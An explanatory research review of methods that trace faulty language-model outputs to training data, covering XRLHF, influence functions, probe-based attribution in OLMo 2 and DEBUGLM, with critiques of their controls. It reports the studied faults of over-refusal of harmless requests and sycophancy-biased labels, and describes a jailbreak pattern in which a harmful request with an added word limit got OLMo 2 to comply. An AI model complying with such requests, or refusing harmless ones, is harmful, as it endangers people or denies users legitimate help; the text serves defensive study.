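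Reversing the label would improve the data for some pairs. In one pair from the dialogue dataset, a person asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The annotator preferred an answer that says "check out this page" without naming a page to one that names Amazon's Seller Central and several other resources. But if the annotator's choice was reasonable and caused problems only on another prompt, reversing the label teaches the reward model something false.

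Liu and colleagues cite *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) for their unlearning step. That paper describes the alternative of removing the examples and training a new model from scratch, which guarantees that they have no influence. Gradient steps on the existing model take much less computation but only approximate this result. Thudi and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the weights of the updated model and those of the retrained one. This measure is noisy, since two training runs on the same data can end with different weights. They tested their own unlearning method on image classifiers and a model trained on film reviews, so their results don't show how well the approximation works for a reward model.

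Liu and colleagues have a second reason for not retraining, apart from the cost: it would also remove whatever good a pair does on other prompts. They therefore use the altered reward model only for the prompts that had bad responses. The policy is tuned to make this quantity as large as possible:

average over bad prompts of r_u(x, y) − β · average over good prompts of KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_u is the altered reward model, and π₀ is the policy that RLHF produced. A prompt is "good" or "bad" according to the policy's earlier response to it. Ordinary RLHF applies the KL penalty to every prompt, but here it applies only to the good ones. This makes some sense, since the aim is to change the responses to the bad prompts. But without the penalty, the policy is free to exploit any errors the reward model makes on those prompts, including new errors that the unlearning step may have added.

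Liu and colleagues say that they cannot unlearn the pairs from the policy directly, because a pair compares two responses and a policy produces only one. But DPO's loss trains a policy on pairs, and it could also be reversed to unlearn them. Other researchers skip the diagnosis and unlearn bad examples directly. Feng, Li and colleagues recommend this in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* as a cheaper route than RLHF, which needs expensive examples of good responses. They start with a collection of undesirable examples, whereas Liu and colleagues start with undesirable outputs and have to find the examples responsible.

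### What to wear to a job interview

Liu and colleagues give one full example of a diagnosis. A user has a job interview at a local coffee shop and asks what to wear. The shop is relaxed and most customers are students, but the user wants to look professional. The model suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt, a cropped sweater or jacket, or perhaps flared trousers.

Liu and colleagues show two of the several preference pairs that the algorithm identified. In the first, someone asks about comfortable, casual trousers for girls. The preferred answer recommends leggings, high-waisted trousers or flared ones, possibly with a cropped jacket. The rejected answer recommends jeans, khakis or workout trousers. Liu and colleagues conclude that this pair led the model to give casual clothing advice for an interview.

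A preference pair teaches a reward model to favour one answer over another. Here both answers are casual, so the difference between their feature vectors should mostly reflect what separates them, such as fashionable leggings rather than plain khakis. It contains little information about whether casual clothes are better than formal ones, even though the preferred answer closely resembles the bad response. If unlearning went far enough to reverse the pair, the reward model would learn to favour khakis. Khakis may suit an interview better, but the change would also worsen the advice given to the person who asked about casual clothes.

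In the second pair, someone preparing for an interview asks whether to pick the nicest clothes available if a stylist is too expensive. The preferred answer says this may be fine, but a stylist might be better if the clothes are worn out. The rejected answer suggests thrift shops. Liu and colleagues point out that the preferred answer never recommends formal clothes, and suggest that the mention of a stylist may have led the model to recommend something stylish. This is a guess based on the similarity between the words "stylist" and "stylish". Earlier in the conversation, the assistant advised the user to ask the stylist for something "dressy", which doesn't fit a recommendation of leggings.

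A counterfactual test would remove the selected pairs, retrain the reward model, and compare its scores for the leggings answer and a more formal one. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test for this example or show how the corrected model answers the question.

Another, simpler explanation is that the training data may contain too few comparisons between formal and casual clothes for interviews. In that case, the first pair is harmless and the remedy is to add data. The study does not cover missing data, but its algorithm does not distinguish missing data from misleading data. It projects every response onto the hull before selecting any pairs, so it always returns a set of pairs to unlearn, even when none of them is at fault.

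### How much the responses improved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. They used open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and ran the original RLHF with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. They set aside 500 prompts from each dataset for validation and had the tuned model answer them. A separate reward model scored the answers. People sorted 50 of the answers into good and bad, and the researchers set the threshold at a score that separated the two groups.

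Between 121 and 147 of the 500 responses (24.2% to 29.4%) fell below the threshold. The algorithm traced them to between 836 and 1,073 preference pairs, slightly over 2% of the reward model's training data. That is about seven pairs per bad response if no pair appears twice.

The main measure was the win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which a judge preferred a model's response to the reference model's. The test prompts were new, and the judges were GPT-4 and the reward model that had identified the bad responses.

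| Task and model | Algorithm | Win rate by reward model | Win rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, opt-1.3B | PPO | 68.3% → 76.4% | 68.0% → 78.5% |
| Dialogue, opt-1.3B | ReMax | 70.6% → 77.2% | 66.9% → 76.1% |
| Dialogue, pythia-2.8B | PPO | 69.8% → 75.8% | 67.5% → 76.5% |
| Dialogue, pythia-2.8B | ReMax | 71.4% → 79.3% | 66.8% → 80.1% |
| Summaries, pythia-2.8B | PPO | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% |
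| Summaries, pythia-2.8B | ReMax | 62.7% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | PPO | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | ReMax | 69.6% → 77.4% | 67.9% → 78.1% |

All sixteen figures rose, by between 4.1 and 13.3 points. Since the test prompts were new, the policy's improvement extended beyond the 500 validation prompts. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so it is hard to know how much the figures would change if they retrained the models.

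They also ran the method without the KL penalty and compared the result directly with the policy before correction. A 50% win rate means the two are equally good.

| | Bad prompts | All validation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 69–81% | 62–79% |
| Without it | 83–92% | 32–51% |

Without the penalty, the policy improved much more on the prompts that had gone wrong but became worse overall in almost every case. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the small set of bad prompts. The method therefore needs the penalty, but this ablation doesn't test the diagnosis, because both versions unlearned the same pairs.

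### Is the gain due to the diagnosis?

Liu and colleagues argue that their explanations are accurate because acting on them improves the responses to the bad prompts. This is only the middle grade of evidence, since no control shows that the choice of pairs mattered. The 69–81% win rate is also weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers selected these prompts.

A low-scoring response may just be an unlucky draw from a policy that usually does better on that prompt. If chance alone decided which 30% of responses fell below the threshold, a second response from the unchanged policy would beat the bad one 85% of the time, since the bad ones rank on average at the 15th percentile. The figure will be lower if some prompts are always difficult, but it should still be above 50%. If Liu and colleagues compared the corrected policy with the stored bad responses, some of the reported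 gain would have appeared without any correction. Having the unchanged policy answer the same prompts again would show how much.

This problem does not affect the results on the full set of 500 validation prompts or on the test prompts, because those responses were not selected for being bad. The main concern there is that the reward model used to pick out the bad responses was also a judge, so its higher scores on new prompts may partly reflect its biases. GPT-4 was not used in the selection, and its ratings showed gains of similar size, which makes it more likely that the responses improved.

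But better responses don't show that the algorithm found the right pairs, and the corrected policy's wins on the good prompts raise a further doubt. For opt-1.3B with PPO, the corrected policy won 79.1% of GPT-4's comparisons on the bad prompts and 70.8% on all prompts. Since 29.4% of the prompts were bad, it must have won about 67% on the good ones. The same calculation gives between 60% and 78% for every combination of model, task, algorithm and judge, assuming the share of bad prompts was the same for PPO and ReMax.

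Responses to the good prompts seem to have improved almost as much as responses to the bad ones, judging by the figures reported by Liu and colleagues. They suggest instead that the lower win rate on all prompts may reflect a minor degradation on the good ones. The KL penalty was supposed to keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour on the good prompts. The improvement may have come because the unlearned pairs had been damaging responses of every kind, or because another round of tuning helped the policy, whichever pairs the reward model had unlearned.

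Two missing controls could help decide between these explanations. The first is to tune the policy on the same prompts with the same KL penalty but use the original reward model. If this gave similar gains, the extra tuning would explain them and unlearning would be unnecessary. The second is to unlearn the same number of randomly chosen pairs, which could also improve responses, for example by weakening an overconfident reward model. A stricter version would choose random pairs on the same topics as the bad prompts, so that only the algorithm's choice of pairs set the real method apart from the control.

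The first control would also require a clearer account of which prompts the policy trained on. In the formula, the policy learns from the bad prompts, but the appendix lists the data for this stage as the unlearned pairs plus the good responses. If the policy trained on the prompts from about 1,000 unlearned pairs, it saw several times as many prompts as the formula implies, and the control would have to include them.

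### Nearby pairs and causes

Even with those controls, closeness in feature space might not identify a cause. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar projection to explain a model's prediction as a mixture of examples that the user chooses freely. A doctor might choose patients she knows. The mixture may help her understand the prediction, but her patients cannot have caused it if the model never trained on them. XRLHF uses only training pairs, so any of them could be a cause, but its calculation is much the same and does not estimate how the reward would change if a pair were missing.

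Crabbé and colleagues also measure the distance between the original point and its projection to detect cases that the chosen examples cannot explain. In the two-number example, a response with the features (0, 0) lies outside the hull. Its projection is (0.5, 0.5), so the algorithm identifies the same two pairs as before. But the response's actual reward is 0, while the projected point's reward is 1.5, so the pairs explain a high reward that the response never had. Liu and colleagues don't report these distances. A large distance would be a useful warning that the relevant data is missing, and that unlearning the nearest pairs may do more harm than good.

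A more basic problem is that preference data determines only differences in reward, while XRLHF explains the reward of a single response. Its diagnosis can therefore change even when the learned preferences don't. Suppose the network added (2, 2) to every feature vector. All rewards would rise by 6, leaving the differences within the pairs, the predicted preferences and the best policy unchanged. But the bad response would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5), and the algorithm would now need all three pairs to reproduce it, with a weight of 0.8 on (3, 3) and 0.1 on each of the others.

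One could avoid this by tracing the difference between the bad response and a better response to the same prompt, because a shift in all the features would cancel out. Liu and colleagues already use such a difference when they set the threshold for unsatisfactory responses, subtracting the score of the reference model's response to the same prompt.

A bad response also need not have had a high reward. As in the returns example, a tuned policy can retain a behavior from the reference model even when the reward model scores another answer higher. The error then comes from earlier training, and no preference pair gave the wrong answer a high reward. XRLHF searches only the reward model's data, so it would still attribute the error to some of the pairs.

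Training can't give every pair a large positive margin if some pairs conflict. A mislabelled pair that contradicts many correct ones may end up with a negative margin, which means its difference has a low reward. The assumption behind the search is therefore least reliable for isolated labelling errors, which are among the faults Liu and colleagues want to correct.

### Finding labels that are known to be wrong

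A tracing method is easier to check when researchers have planted the fault themselves. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with helpfulness data from Anthropic-HH, the source of the dialogue dataset that Liu and colleagues used. They made two training sets from 15,000 preference pairs, flipping 6.56% of the labels in one to favour longer responses and 4.17% in the other to favour sycophantic ones. They then trained a reward model on each set and tried to find the flipped labels.

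Like Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, they used influence functions, in this case with a validation set chosen to be free of the planted bias:

influence of pair i = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

The term ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that pair, and ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss, because the same push moves the model further in directions where the loss is flat. A positive result means that giving the pair slightly more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it.

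The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on the distance between training and validation examples or on the reward model's uncertainty. Unlike XRLHF, the distance methods compare pairs with good examples rather than with a bad response, but their weak results are still a reason not to assume that distance can identify harmful pairs.

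The method also worked on the original data, where nobody had flipped any labels. Human reviewers checked the 100 pairs that the method ranked as most harmful for length bias and judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But 38 of the labels in the top-ranked group were correct, so developers who unlearned or reversed all 100 would damage many good examples.

Min and colleagues then reversed the labels of pairs that ranked as harmful and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose on the validation sets, but they had used those same sets to find the pairs, so the improvement is partly circular. The choice of validation set also matters. When they replaced the length validation set with examples from another dataset, the success measure fell from 0.8 to 0.62.

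Influence functions could also answer Liu and colleagues' question, because any other quantity that depends on the model can replace the validation loss in the formula. One such quantity is the difference in reward between the leggings answer and a more formal answer to the interview question. The formula would then estimate how much each pair contributed to the wrong ranking, without relying on the reward of a single response.

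*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, 2026) describes preference data in terms people can interpret, including how much weight individual annotators give to particular features. These descriptions could help identify faults that many pairs share, which are hard to recognise from seven examples at a time.

The most informative next experiment for XRLHF would be to plant labels like those Min and colleagues used, wait for them to produce bad responses, and count how often the algorithm selects the planted pairs. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or an independent replication of the original results. Liu and colleagues hope to make the method fast enough to use during a conversation. When a user rejected a response, the system would find the pairs that led to it, unlearn them and answer again. One user's complaint would then change the model before anyone had checked whether those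 pairs caused the response.

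## Testing a traced cause by retraining OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a tracing method other than XRLHF and checked whether the preference pairs it selected mattered more than other pairs. Liu and colleagues did not make this check for XRLHF. Xiao and Aranguri traced a fault in OLMo 2, an open language model, to some of its preference pairs, removed or changed those pairs, and retrained the model. They then did the same with randomly chosen pairs. Few outsiders can run such a test, because it requires the training data and a copy of the model from before it was trained on that data. AllenAI, which developed OLMo 2, publishes both.

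AllenAI first fine-tuned OLMo 2 on examples of good responses and then tuned it with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, AllenAI collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and one chosen at random from the rest became the rejected one.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

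After DPO, OLMo 2 still refused plain harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction about form. For example, it refused when a user asked for something harmful to yell at their parents, but sometimes complied if the user added that the answer should have no more than 50 words. Other additions, such as a request for formal English, had the same effect.

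Xiao and Aranguri measured this on 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 responses to each. OLMo 2 7B gave a harmful response 7.63% of the time and the 32B model about 25% of the time, though both almost never did so before DPO. GPT-5-mini judged which responses were harmful, and its labels matched a human's on 90.6% of a sample of 500. Safety tests usually pose a harmful request without such additions, which may be why nobody had noticed the fault.

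### Comparing two differences

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Xiao and Aranguri average one layer's activations over all the tokens of a response r to a prompt p, which gives a single list, ā(p, r). They compute every list with the model from before DPO so that the lists are comparable.

Take a prompt that the model answered with r₀ before DPO and with r₁ after it. The behaviour-change vector is

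v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

Each preference pair gets a datapoint vector in the same way, where w is the preferred response and l the rejected one:

v_pair = ā(p, w) − ā(p, l)

The first vector, v_behaviour, describes how the model's answer changed, and the second, v_pair, describes the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The method ranks the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is v_behaviour · v_pair divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

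Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the change from refusing to complying was (3, 4). A pair in which the preferred response complies and the other refuses might have the vector (6, 8), with a similarity of 1. A pair with the opposite preference might have (−3, −4), with a similarity of −1. A pair whose responses differ only in length might have (4, −3), with a similarity of 0, which would put it in the middle of the ranking.

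Because both vectors are differences between responses, anything the two responses share cancels out. XRLHF lacked this protection because it traced the features of a single response. But cosine similarity ignores the vectors' length, so a pair whose responses barely differ can rank as high as one whose responses differ greatly.

Xiao and Aranguri found this fault without looking for it. They computed the similarities between a random sample of user prompts and a random sample of preference pairs, then used an algorithm to group the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group concerned bold type, which the model used about six times as often after DPO. Another concerned greetings, which the model answered at greater length after DPO. A third contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO and answered after it. A person still had to read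 the groups and decide which mattered.

To trace the third group, Xiao and Aranguri needed a vector specific to this fault. Grok 4.1 wrote 8,000 harmful prompts, and the two versions of the model answered each one 100 times with an added instruction and 100 times without. Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 prompts that produced toxic answers only after DPO and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors and called the result the probing vector.

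They first tested the vector by adding it, at double strength, to the activations of the model before DPO. The model then complied with 29% of the harmful requests that had an added instruction, up from 0%, but its compliance with the same requests without the instruction barely changed. The vector therefore captures this fault and not harmfulness in general. This test shows what the fault looks like inside the model, but the pairs at the top of the ranking might not have caused it.

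### What the pairs taught

In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the user made a harmful request, the preferred response complied, and the rejected response refused. In one, the user asked for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi. The preferred response called him "dumber than a turnip and twice as foul", and the rejected response was "I can't assist with that."

Xiao and Aranguri describe such pairs as mislabelled. That is fair when the request is dangerous, but many people would prefer the turnip response to the refusal. The diagnosis holds whether the label is a mistake or a reasonable choice, because training on a pair where the compliant response was chosen pushes the model towards complying. But the distinction matters for the repair, since reversing a reasonable label teaches the model to refuse harmless jokes.

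Other pairs in the data preferred refusal, so the dataset trained the model both to comply and to refuse. An earlier cause is that GPT-4o gave its highest grade to responses that complied. A developer could correct that by changing the rubric, which would also keep the problem out of the next dataset. Xiao and Aranguri tested only changes to the pairs.

### Retraining with and without the pairs

For each test they either removed 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one, and then repeated the DPO stage from the beginning. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.63% for the original model. "Gradients" and "model judge" are alternative methods of ranking the pairs.

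| Ranking | Removed: 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | Switched: 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest on the probing vector, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is the strongest of the three grades of evidence for a diagnosis, because the control removed the same amount of data and differed only in which pairs were removed. The published margins of error, at most half a point, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests how large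 that variation is. The 3.8-point gap between removing traced pairs and removing random ones is much larger than that 1.5-point spread.

Switching the labels of the same 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%, but the rate after switching 30,000 random labels was also much lower, at 4.96%. So 2.7 points of the six-point reduction from switching did not depend on diagnosis. Compared with their own controls, removal lowered the rate by 3.8 points and switching by 3.3. The relative reduction was still larger for switching, which produced 67% fewer harmful responses than its control, against 57% for removal.

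Random switching may help because wrong labels cancel correct ones. This would weaken the overall effect of DPO and leave the model closer to how it was before DPO, when it almost never complied. Two of the three capability tests fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 53.8% before DPO and 72.5% after it, and random switching lowered the score to 68.5%. On XSTest, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests before DPO and 6.8% after it, and random switching raised the rate to 10.8%. The third test, which measures instruction following, doesn't fit, because random switching raised the score slightly even though the model had scored lower before DPO.

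Switching the traced pairs did about as much damage to the model's other behavior as switching random ones. The GSM8K score fell to 68.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose to 11.2%. Removing the traced pairs left the GSM8K score unchanged at 72.9% and raised refusals only to 9.2%. A developer who cares about more than this one fault might therefore choose removal.

Removing the pairs is also a better test of the diagnosis than switching them, because it shows what the model would have done if it had never seen them. Switching adds 30,000 pairs that train the opposite behavior, which could suppress a fault that came from somewhere else.

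### Rival rankings and their prices

With 3,000 pairs removed, both rival methods clearly beat the probing vector. The model judge had rated the toxicity of the two responses in each pair and ranked first the pairs whose preferred response was much more toxic than the rejected one, which is the problem the diagnosis identified. Removing the top pairs in this ranking, fewer than 1% of the total, cut the harmful rate by more than half. Removing more pairs from the judge's list did not help further, perhaps because it had already found most of the obviously toxic ones.

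The gradient method, adapted from an earlier method called LESS, ranks pairs by how closely training on them would move the model's weights in the same direction as training on the 150 examples of the fault. Its lead over the probing vector was largest when Xiao and Aranguri switched 12,000 labels. The gradient method lowered the rate of the fault to 2.57%, compared with 6.33% for the probing vector, which did worse than switching random labels. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that switching needs some minimum number of corrected pairs to work, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient method worked with 12,000.

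They also tried a judge that scored responses for both instruction-following and toxicity, since the fault seems to involve both. They report that this judge generally did worse than one that scored only toxicity, although in their results it did better in three of the six comparisons. It is still unclear why an added instruction matters so much.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with the probing vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the model judge. These figures cover only the ranking. To build the probing vector, the two versions of the model also wrote 3.2 million responses to the 8,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini rated them. The gradient method relied on this work too, because it used the 150 prompts that came out of it. The toxicity judge needed none of it, so it may well be the cheapest way to investigate a single fault that someone can already describe.

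### Removing whole source models

The preferred responses came from 20 models, some of which appeared among the top-ranked pairs more often than their share of the data would predict. If the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs were spread evenly, they would include 0.8% of each model's preferred responses, but they included 1.87% of InternLM-2.5-20B's. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing a response from any of the four most over-represented models and trained again.

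Removing the four models that the probing vector identified lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%. A variant of the ranking compares each pair with the 150 behaviour-change vectors separately and takes the best match. This variant identified a slightly different four, including GPT-4o, and removing them lowered the rate to 1.17%, the lowest in the study. The GSM8K score was 74.2%, slightly above the original.

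This result is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than the earlier ones. The four models had supplied the preferred response in 92,622 pairs, so the test removed at least a quarter of the data, three times as much as the next largest removal. The four models that the toxicity judge picked had supplied only 32,099, and removing them left the rate at 3.03%. No run tested the removal of four randomly chosen models, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from which models were removed and how much from the amount of data removed.

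### Votes against refusals

Human voters can produce the same fault. In LMArena, a public website where people compare the answers of two models, Movva found that a response that refuses the request is 31 percentage points less likely to win, after controlling for length. Annotators of another dataset, HH-RLHF, favoured refusing violent or illegal requests, so developers who mix the two datasets are training the model on opposing preferences.

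The method uses only the data and doesn't start from a bad output. It turns the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small network then breaks each difference into a few of 32 recurring features, and a language model describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". A regression estimates how much each feature affects the vote. Predictions from these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as those of an ordinary reward model.

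The repair relabeled the LMArena pairs in which people had voted for a harmful answer over a refusal. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 37%, and general performance did not suffer. Movva warns that the features may only correlate with what people prefer, but adds that a model can learn from a correlation just as well. That seems right for this repair, because it targets what a model learns from the labels rather than why the voters chose them.

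### Influence functions

Influence functions, which Min and colleagues used to find flipped labels, can estimate the effect of a training example on any quantity f that depends on the model's parameters θ, such as the probability of a particular answer. The gradient of f then takes the place of the validation gradient, while ∇ℓ_i is still the gradient of the loss on the example and H the curvature of the training loss:

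influence of example i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

A model with one parameter shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the parameter θ is the model's answer to how many days a customer has to return an item. The model learns from four web pages, three that say 14 days and one that says 30, and the loss on each page is half the squared error. Training settles on the average, 18. The gradient for the 30-day page is 18 − 30 = −12, and both H and ∇f are 1, so the page's influence is 12. Removing the page takes away its weight of one quarter, so the formula predicts that the answer will fall by 3, to 15. The true answer without that page is 14. The prediction is off by 1 because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and removing one of four pages is a much larger change.

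Even with an approximation of H, the scores take a lot of computation. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimated that scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters would take 145 hours on one high-end processor. They reduced this to 7.5 hours, mainly by scoring with a smaller model.

Leaving H out and comparing only gradients takes less compute. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried both methods on their summary data. Gradients alone did about as well as chance at finding the most harmful pairs, while influence functions had given a small improvement. But gradients were better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs that looked most helpful by gradients reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

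### When removal changes little

Removing traced examples worked for OLMo 2, but in several other cases it has hardly worked. Coalson and colleagues trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to find the documents that made it toxic. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of them reduced it by a third and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

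They reduced toxicity much more by keeping the documents and penalising the worst tokens in them. The model is trained to predict normal tokens but penalised for predicting the 2% of tokens that influence scores identify as most responsible for toxicity. In models of up to about a billion parameters, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level, or slightly lower. For one of these models, the penalty cut toxicity from 0.585 to 0.118, while filtering out toxic documents with the same classifier that scored the results cut it only to 0.375. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of error, from 18.7 to 22.2.

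In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a later model, OLMo 3, shows after supervised fine-tuning, the stage when it learns to imitate good responses. The habits included using bold type, giving both sides of every question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several tracing methods to find the examples that seemed responsible, but retraining without those examples generally changed the habits no more than removing random ones did. Removing all bold markers from the training data didn't stop the model from using bold type. Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of the habits, which suggests that the model had them from earlier training and almost any fine-tuning would bring them out.

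The main exception was refusal, which did respond to filtering. Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2 to fix only one fault, which involved refusal. Their method also linked the model's bold type and long greetings to particular pairs, but they did not remove those pairs and retrain. Rosser and Lee's results are a reason to doubt that removing them would have worked, though those results come from a smaller training run and a different stage.

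The traced examples may have been a cause even if retraining without them doesn't fix the output. This would be a case of preemption if thousands of other examples produce the same habit.

### Rewriting the traced examples

A training example can be a good place to make a repair even if removing it makes no difference. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit that a question has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by how much each seemed to increase or decrease this behavior, and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. They did this for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, starting each model's training runs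 from the same point and keeping the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the traced examples had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting their answers as admissions of ignorance made all four models more likely to admit ignorance, and rewriting them as confident answers did the reverse. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. One of the traced questions asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compares them anyway, so changing that answer could plausibly teach a model when to admit ignorance.

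The results for refusing harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 show the contrast. The first column is the model's safety score on harmful prompts designed to get past its defences. The second is its score on XSTest, which here falls when the model refuses harmless requests. The influence function rated "supportive" examples as encouraging refusal and "opposing" examples as discouraging it.

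| Change to the training data | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete opposing examples | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Rewrite supportive examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite opposing examples as refusals | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly discouraged refusal had no effect on safety. Rewriting traced examples improved safety, while rewriting random ones barely did. But rewriting the traced examples also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the examples they used to define refusal, which were too broad.

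The ranking contains useful information, since the same rewriting had a larger effect on the traced examples than on random ones, but it doesn't show which examples caused the original behaviour. The largest safety gain came from rewriting the supportive examples, which the influence function estimated were already helping. The ranking seems to pick out questions on which a new answer will teach the model a lot. A successful rewrite is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis, and the same caution applies to switching labels.

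### A model that names its dataset

All these methods look for the source of a behaviour after training. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prepares for the search during training. It gives each training dataset a tag and trains the model on every example in two forms, once as usual and once with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a dataset's tag, while ordinary users never see the tags.

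The researchers trained two models of 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. On new questions from these datasets, the models' built-in tags named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which only had to sort the finished answers by dataset, was right about 98% of the time. On questions that combined two datasets, the tags did better, identifying both in more than 99% of cases, compared with about 95% for the classifier.

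The tags also allow a quick repair. Mo and colleagues trained the models to refuse a question if the developer had put the tag of the question's dataset in front of it. The models then refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others. Blocking a dataset takes no retraining, so a developer could do it within minutes of finding a problem. But it doesn't change what the model has learned, and it works only for datasets that had tags from the start.

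The tracing score measures whether the tag matches the dataset that the question came from, not whether that dataset caused the answer. Qwen-3-8B, one of the two base models, answered 77.1% of the questions on hazardous knowledge correctly before this training and 78.2% afterwards, so the tagged dataset must have contributed little to most of its correct answers. Yet the trained model attributed all its answers to that dataset.

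## Training a model to find and correct its own reasoning errors

A bad output can also come from a single faulty step in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In self-correction, the same model that made the error looks for it by rereading its answer, then revises the answer, with or without outside feedback.

When a faulty reasoning step causes a wrong answer, the step itself has a cause in the model's weights. Revising the reasoning corrects that one answer but doesn't change the weights. Training a model to revise its reasoning does change them, but it may only teach the model to catch its errors, without removing the weakness that produces them.

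### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct itself, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, locate the first wrong step, and repair that step. It can have one of these abilities without the others. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model with 7 billion parameters detected an error but didn't locate it. The problem asks what percentage of each day a caretaker who works eight hours a day will spend cleaning 80 classrooms over five days, at 15 minutes each. The model correctly calculated that the cleaning takes 1,200 minutes, but it divided this by the 480 minutes in one workday and got 250%. It noted that the percentage can't be more than 100, then rechecked its work and repeated the same division several times. Its mistake was to compare five days' cleaning with one day's hours, and the right answer is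 50%.

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) traced the failure to finding errors rather than correcting them. The models tested were poor at finding mistakes even in clear-cut cases. But when the researchers told a model where its mistake was and had it go back to that point, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

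*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that had reported successful self-correction and found that many had made the task too easy. Some used the correct answers to decide which responses the model should revise, which nobody could do in real use. Others started from needlessly poor first attempts. In one study, the prompt for the first attempt included examples with the wrong labels, while the prompt for the correction had proper instructions.

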